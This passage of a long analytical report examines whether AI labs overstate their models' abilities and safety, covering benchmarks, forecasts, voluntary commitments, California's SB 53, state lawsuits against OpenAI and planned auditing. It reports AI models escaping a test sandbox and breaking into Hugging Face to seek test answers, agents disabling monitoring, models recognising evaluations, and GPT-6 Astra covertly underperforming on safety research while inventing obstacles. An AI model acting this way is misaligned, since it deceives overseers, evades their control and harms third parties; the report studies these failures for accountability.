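| 2026 | Very hard journal cases, doctors with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 2026 | More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

Microsoft had exaggerated the gap between its system and a working doctor, but not the system's accuracy, since the AI's own result barely changed. The studies may have differed in other ways, so the reference materials may not explain the whole change in the gap. Even at 1.7 to 1, the AI did far better than the physicians, and people who dismissed the 2025 announcement as a publicity stunt were more wrong than Microsoft was. But both studies used simulated cases and did not measure whether patients get better when their doctors use the system.

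### What AI does to people's work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025) tests a common sales pitch, that AI can do a professional's job. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

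A firm that advertised AI as a replacement for freelancers in October 2025 would have been wrong about 97.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, the same claim would have been wrong about less than 60%, which is still an exaggeration but a much smaller one. AI can now improve so quickly that a study of its abilities is out of date before it is published.

Completing a project also does not necessarily make a company more productive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. The gap between coding and releases could exist because coding is only part of the work. Suppose that coding takes 36 per cent of the work on a release, and that deciding what to build, testing it and talking to users take the rest. If AI makes the coding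 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77 per cent, of the original time, so the team can make about 30 per cent more releases.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers did double the number of changes they proposed, and the share that had to be undone did not rise, so the extra code is not necessarily bad. A lab may therefore be right that its AI doubles the amount of code, but a customer who expects twice as many products will be disappointed.

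In October 2026 Google DeepMind made a modest claim about AI's effect on its own research, despite having commercial reasons to make a bolder one. It reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the lab's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed the unusually strong score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

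Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, made a bolder claim in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His claim and the October report could both be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI might do a growing share of the work while progress only keeps its old pace, or AI might have begun to matter more during the autumn. But the October report included measurements and the interview apparently did not, so the report deserves more weight until the lab publishes newer figures.

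### How the labs' forecasts turned out

Lab leaders often make predictions, and a few of the best-known ones are specific enough to check.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI): within five years, programs will read legal documents and give medical advice | March 2021 | Right |
| Elon Musk (xAI): AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year | March 2024 | Wrong |
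| Altman: in 2025, AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | Mostly too early |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic): AI will write 90 per cent of code in three to six months | March 2025 | Too early for the software industry as a whole |
| Altman: 2026 will probably bring systems that can find new insights | June 2025 | Right |

Altman's 2021 forecast sounded extravagant when the best models could barely hold a conversation. By its deadline, lawyers were using AI for research, and Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions. His 2025 forecast about new insights came true in mathematics months before its deadline. Musk's forecast was clearly wrong, since the best agent in late 2025 could complete only one freelance project in 40. Amodei was wrong about the date, but by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs.

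These are famous statements, not a random sample, so they can't show how often lab leaders' forecasts are right. They do suggest that lab leaders have predicted what AI would be able to do better than how quickly other companies would change because of it. Words like "may" also protect speakers from being proved wrong. Altman's forecast about agents was hardly a commitment, although investors and journalists treated it as one.

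In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told investors that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (Willison 2025). Meta missed that goal, but setting a goal is different from falsely claiming to have met it. Meta did overstate Llama 4's performance in April, when it used a special version of the model to make it look as though the company had come close to its goal.

### Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

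Critics suspect labs of boasting when they describe their models as dangerous, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is powerful. The suspicion dates back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text, because it feared people would use it for deception and abuse. OpenAI released the model in stages, and when it published the full version that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

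GPT-2 now looks harmless, so the critics were largely right about that model. But OpenAI had described its decision to withhold the full model at first as an experiment, and admitted that the decision might be wrong. It had warned cautiously of a possible danger, which many headlines presented as a real one.

The charge of overstatement looks much weaker for Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to the model because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and let selected organisations use it first to fix their own systems. The announcement brought Anthropic enormous publicity, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

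Other models soon went further. In December 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no planted weakness, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so a real company with alert security staff would be a harder target. Even so, the institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both models' hacking abilities as "Critical".

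This shows that Anthropic's warning was more than advertising, though not that the labs had pure motives. But the institute's tests cover hacking, and they provide little support for broader warnings, such as the prediction that AI will escape human control. Those warnings are still forecasts, which people have to judge by the arguments for them.

### Which claims have held up

Claims that a model can perform a hard, well-defined task have held up best. AI has made mathematical discoveries, outperformed doctors on difficult cases and become a serious hacking threat, all of which critics called hype when labs predicted them. Comparisons with people and rival models have been less reliable, because the company making them usually chose the opponent, the test or the model version. Claims that AI will soon transform businesses have mostly been premature.

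Under the substantiation rule, speakers must have evidence for a claim when they make it, so being proved right later is not a defence. Weil had no evidence that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, even though a later model solved far more of them. But the later model's success should make regulators careful about the remedy. If officials had responded to the Erdős episode by forbidding labs to say that AI could do original mathematics, the ban would have been out of date within a year. An order not to make such claims without reliable evidence, like the one Workado received, would still make sense.

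## Have AI labs overstated how safe their models are?

AI labs have probably overstated how safe their models are in some cases, although no court seems to have ruled on the question yet. In the strongest example, California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing dangerous models under strict control, and in July 2026 some of those models escaped containment and broke into another company's systems. But unlike the makers of the patent medicine Liquozone, OpenAI has also published unfavorable findings about its own products.

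Safety claims are harder to check than capability claims. One correct proof shows that a model can prove a theorem. A safety claim means that something rarely or never happens, and even a thousand tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure in the next one.

### What the labs promise

Labs mostly offer four assurances: that they tested a model before release, that its safeguards match its risks, that the company follows its own safety framework, and that the product suits young users. Even a true claim about testing is of little use to customers unless they also know what the tests could have caught. The claims about safeguards and the framework depend on rules the lab wrote for itself. The lab sets thresholds for dangerous abilities such as hacking, promises extra safeguards for any model that crosses one, runs the tests, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The claim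 about young users is closest to ordinary advertising, and consumer law already covers it.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team doing this research never received anything close to that. OpenAI broke up the team the same month. A broken promise is not an exaggerated claim if the speaker meant it at the time. But OpenAI published no accounts of the computing power the team received, so outsiders could not check whether it kept its promise.

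### Did companies keep their voluntary commitments?

The best-known promises date from 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another and governments, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Nine more companies signed over the following year.

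Wang, Huang and colleagues checked all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into specific criteria and gave each company credit for the criteria its public disclosures showed it had met. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17 per cent on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

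These scores measure only public evidence, so a company with excellent security might sensibly keep the details private and score zero. But the companies made the commitments to earn the public's trust, which requires evidence the public can see. The result is best read as showing that, for nearly half of what the companies had promised, outsiders had no adequate evidence that they were doing it.

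The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants AI development to slow down, uses a panel of experts instead. For its summer 2025 index, the panel graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people. The index is weaker evidence than the scoring by Wang and colleagues, because the group has a cause to promote and expert grades involve a lot of judgment.

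Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, and published a short one about three weeks later. It had called the first release "experimental", a label Meta also used for its customised Llama 4. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking an international pledge it had signed in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. A promise to report on every release commits a company to little if the company can avoid reporting on a public release by calling it an experiment.

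### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

Labs also support their safety claims with benchmark scores. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked what those benchmarks measure. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting progress in ability as progress in safety.

Researchers combined the scores of several dozen models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to best account for the differences between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two ranked the models identically, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, a test of moral judgment.

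A lab that trained a bigger model and did no safety work could therefore expect better scores on both. The improvement would be real, since a model that knows more will mislead people less often about questions such as whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis. But it would be poor evidence that the model won't deceive people when it has something to gain.

Some measures of bias, however, correlated only weakly with ability, and more capable models looked less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons or hacking. When a company announces a higher safety score, the study gives buyers and officials reason to ask how much the score would have risen anyway as models became more capable. It does not show that safety research is worthless. The models it covered are now old, and the correlations may have changed, but the method works on any set of models.

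### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models and writing safety frameworks. It also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside research with charitable donors. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in their models.

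That agreement could be useful. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all members of the Forum, have disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. If the first lab to have such an accident quickly told the others how it happened, they could close the same gap. It isn't public whether any of them did.

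The Forum does not inspect, grade or fine its members. The nuclear industry's institute had inspectors, an insurer who saw the grades and a regulator to turn to. The Forum has no equivalents, and it is not well placed to acquire them because its members compete fiercely and guard the details of their models. It is closer to a technical society than a self-regulatory body, and a lab's membership is no evidence for its safety claims.

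### California's duty to tell the truth

California turned some of these voluntary practices into law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of the most heavily trained models that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days
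- publish a report on each new model, with a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks
- report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The Act also forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Prosecutors under the Sherley Amendment of 1912 had to prove that a medicine seller meant to deceive, which protected sellers who had never tested anything. California's exception is narrower, because a lab that falsely says its model is safe breaks the law if it had no reasonable grounds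 for the claim, even if it sincerely believed it.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Florida's lawyers put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation is little more than a millionth of that. The publicity would probably hurt the company more than the penalty.

The Act covers a narrow range of harms. A risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk that a chatbot gives one teenager dangerous advice does not qualify. The legislature also left each company to write the framework it must follow, so the company decides how strict its duties under that framework are.

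### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the Act came within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first the company had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, pointed out that the framework required special safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), the group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

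OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

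A second problem with OpenAI's answer is that the company, by its own account, had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks unaided. OpenAI's evidence may have been adequate, but it supported a statement like "our tests found no sign of long-range autonomy" better than a flat statement that the model lacked it.

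California's attorney general would not say whether the office was investigating, and no ruling on the allegation has become public. OpenAI would probably rely on the good-faith exception, and a court might accept its reading as reasonable. That would give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous document against the party that wrote it. If officials applied this principle to safety frameworks, a lab would gain by writing clearly and by publishing clarifications before it releases a model instead of on the same day.

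### Florida and eight other states

None of the state suits against OpenAI has produced a finding on the facts so far, and OpenAI contests the states' allegations.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, and also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The suit relied on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Florida had opened a criminal investigation the month before, after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and a man who shot and killed two people at Florida State University in 2025.

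The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) combines quite different kinds of claims. One is Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which a court might well treat as puffery. Others are messages telling parents that the product was safe for teenagers, which are easier to test because investigators can open an account in a 14-year-old's name and see how the product responds.

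Florida also objects that OpenAI's advertisements, which show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, don't mention that it makes mistakes. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT carries a notice saying it can make mistakes. Tesla made a similar argument about its manual, and both arguments are weak because people see the advertisement first.

Florida's own evidence should be read carefully. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the state's complaint cites a 2025 study of AI assistants and news, led by the BBC for the European Broadcasting Union, and says that about 45 per cent of answers were faulty. That figure covers four companies' assistants and counts answers with any significant problem, most often poor sourcing. About 20 per cent of answers had major inaccuracies, which is still a lot but less than half the figure in the complaint, and AI has improved since the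 study.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They too relied on consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while it was "coaching people to commit suicide".

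OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. This helps OpenAI defend its present conduct more than its past conduct, because critics can ask why the earlier version was suitable for teenagers without these protections.

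The eight states suing OpenAI have to show that its assurances were likely to mislead, not that ChatGPT is dangerous for most people. More than a billion people use AI, so terrible conversations will happen even if they are extremely rare, and a few transcripts cannot establish how rare they are. Records of what OpenAI knew about their frequency, and when, would be much better evidence, and the states can demand those records in court. The companies have reason to take such cases seriously. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the cases followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

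### The Hugging Face intrusion

California's case concerns models that the public had never used. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. Labs commonly turn off a model's safeguards for such tests, because they can't measure its hacking ability if it refuses to try. The test's safety then depends on the "sandbox", a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet.

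The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California says about 700 AI agents carried out the attack over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents got into five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. It acknowledged in a report on 26 August that the models had bypassed the controls isolating them and had also compromised parts of its own research systems.

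California opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and served it with a subpoena at the end of that month, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it monitored its experiments closely and ran them in secure sandboxes, while it ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

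If that account is right, it is the most damaging fact in the case. A company could honestly have believed in a sandbox that later failed, because a model might find an unknown flaw in any sandbox. But a company that says it watches its models constantly should notice hundreds of them attacking someone else for two and a half days.

California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had published only 27 such incidents. The gap doesn't prove deception, because the two counts may use different definitions and some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial. The published figure would be misleading if OpenAI had let readers believe it was complete.

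SB 53 probably did not require the company to report most of them. Under the Act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so the state's new law may not have required the company to report what most people would call a serious AI accident.

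That may be one reason California brought the suit under two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights a whole community shares. It suits this case because the victim was not a customer who had relied on OpenAI's assurances. It can also cover how companies promote a product. California courts held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

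The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests models, to take any profits from the alleged violations, and to fine each of two defendants $2,500 per violation. Eighty violations by each defendant would bring only $400,000 in fines, so the order to change testing matters much more than the fines.

OpenAI objects that California has singled it out over a problem every major lab has found. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with such behaviour, including detailed technical reports and stronger safeguards. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's objection. They are relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but hardly at all to whether its earlier statements were accurate.

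### Labs that publish bad news

A company that systematically exaggerated the safety of its models would not have published *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks*, which OpenAI released on 4 November 2026. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they asked it to help with certain safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as improving AI's abilities and about 10 per cent when it was described as safety research, without disclosing that it was holding back. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company could not find the exact cause.

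An advertiser would not choose to announce this fault, which also undermines one of the industry's main hopes, that AI will do much of the work of making AI safe. Disclosing it is far more useful than an assurance of safety, because other labs can check their own models for it.

Such candour is limited evidence, because a lab decides which studies to run and which to release, and readers can't infer that whatever it left out was fine. Frank reports also build a reputation for honesty that a company may use to make its other claims more believable. Still, they are good reason to reject the simplest version of the charge, that labs hide whatever is inconvenient.

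### Does disclosure invite lawsuits?

California used some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, which other labs have probably noticed. According to Boone, the state's complaint cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

Suppose a lab has an accident that no outsider knows about, and that getting caught hiding it would cost the lab three times as much as it would lose in lawsuits and customers by publishing it. A lab that cares only about money will keep quiet unless the chance of discovery is more than one in three. Many accidents inside a lab's own systems are probably less likely than that to come out.

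A truthfulness duty like the one in SB 53 can have a similar effect. Because it punishes false statements, vague ones are safest, as supplement sellers found. The Act limits this by requiring large developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries, and by exempting incident reports from public records requests. But developers can largely decide how much detail to include.

In its case, California complains at least as much about what OpenAI withheld as about what it published, and accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI released its report on covert underperformance three weeks after eight states had sued it and while California was investigating. So the lawsuits have not stopped disclosure, though nobody outside the company can tell what it decided to leave out.

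Legislators can encourage disclosure by raising the penalty for hiding an accident or by reducing the risks of being honest about it. If the penalty for hiding an accident rose from 30 to 100, silence would be worthwhile only when the chance of discovery was below 10 per cent. American pilots who report their own mistakes within ten days to a system run by NASA generally escape penalties, as long as the mistake was inadvertent and not a crime. American courts also generally refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that owners are not afraid to make them. A similar rule for AI could protect a prompt and complete incident report while leaving the lab liable for the damage and for any false assurance it gave beforehand.

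### Tests that a model can recognise

Even an honest lab may not know how safe its model is, because the model may behave better when it is being tested. Volkswagen designed some of its diesel cars to do this. Their software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI model can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anybody intending it, since test scenarios tend to look artificial.

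In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using a mix of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one of each at random, the best model they studied, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models appear to be better at telling the difference. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

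A good test result is much less informative if the model recognised the test, although recognising a test does not prove that the model is hiding anything. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of situations it thinks are real, never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested, and recognises nine tests out of ten. If a lab runs 1,000 tests, only about 100 of them could reveal the misbehaviour. The lab should expect to see one failure, a rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. In that case it could truthfully report that its model had passed all 1,000 tests, which would mislead customers.

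Researchers can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations, looking inside the model for signs that it has detected a test, or watching how it behaves after release. Each method helps, but none gives the certainty of a mathematical proof checked in Lean. For now, a lab with good evidence can honestly report what it tested, what it found and how often the model seemed to detect the test. A lab that calls its model "safe" without these qualifications is claiming more than anyone can currently show.

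### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Mascellino describes four layers of checks. Each company controls its models during training and use, including stopping them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

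The summer's break-ins gave the signatories good reason to promise this, so the Accord is a response more to accidents than to exposed exaggerations. It creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although according to its text, the measures might eventually become law.

In December the administration's AI task force added dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The task force set no date for the auditors to finish. A company can therefore announce in January that it has an outside auditor before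 the auditor has examined anything, and many people will hear the announcement as a safety claim.

The chemical industry's outside auditors mainly checked management systems, with no detectable effect on safety or pollution. The Accord sets AI's auditors a better question, which is whether the controls are working. To answer it they would need to see more than a company's policies and published reports:

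- **Every incident, including minor ones.** An auditor who saw only the 27 cases OpenAI published would have judged a different company from one who saw more than 80.
- **Unreleased models, with their safeguards off.** The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so a check of products on sale would have missed them.
- **The complete record of tests.** If a lab ran a test ten times and reported the best result, the auditor should know about the other nine, and about any sign that the model recognised the test.
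- **The monitoring system in use.** Auditors could stage harmless escapes without warning the staff who watch for them, and count how many the staff catch and how quickly.

Auditors would also have to choose their own samples and be paid regardless of what they conclude. The companies hire them, so auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient.

Auditors would also need somewhere to report serious problems. The nuclear industry's institute can take them to a federal regulator that can shut down a plant, whereas an AI auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The government might yet provide an alternative. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. The task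 force has also told labs to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But it has not said publicly what it would do to a company whose auditor found that the controls did not work.
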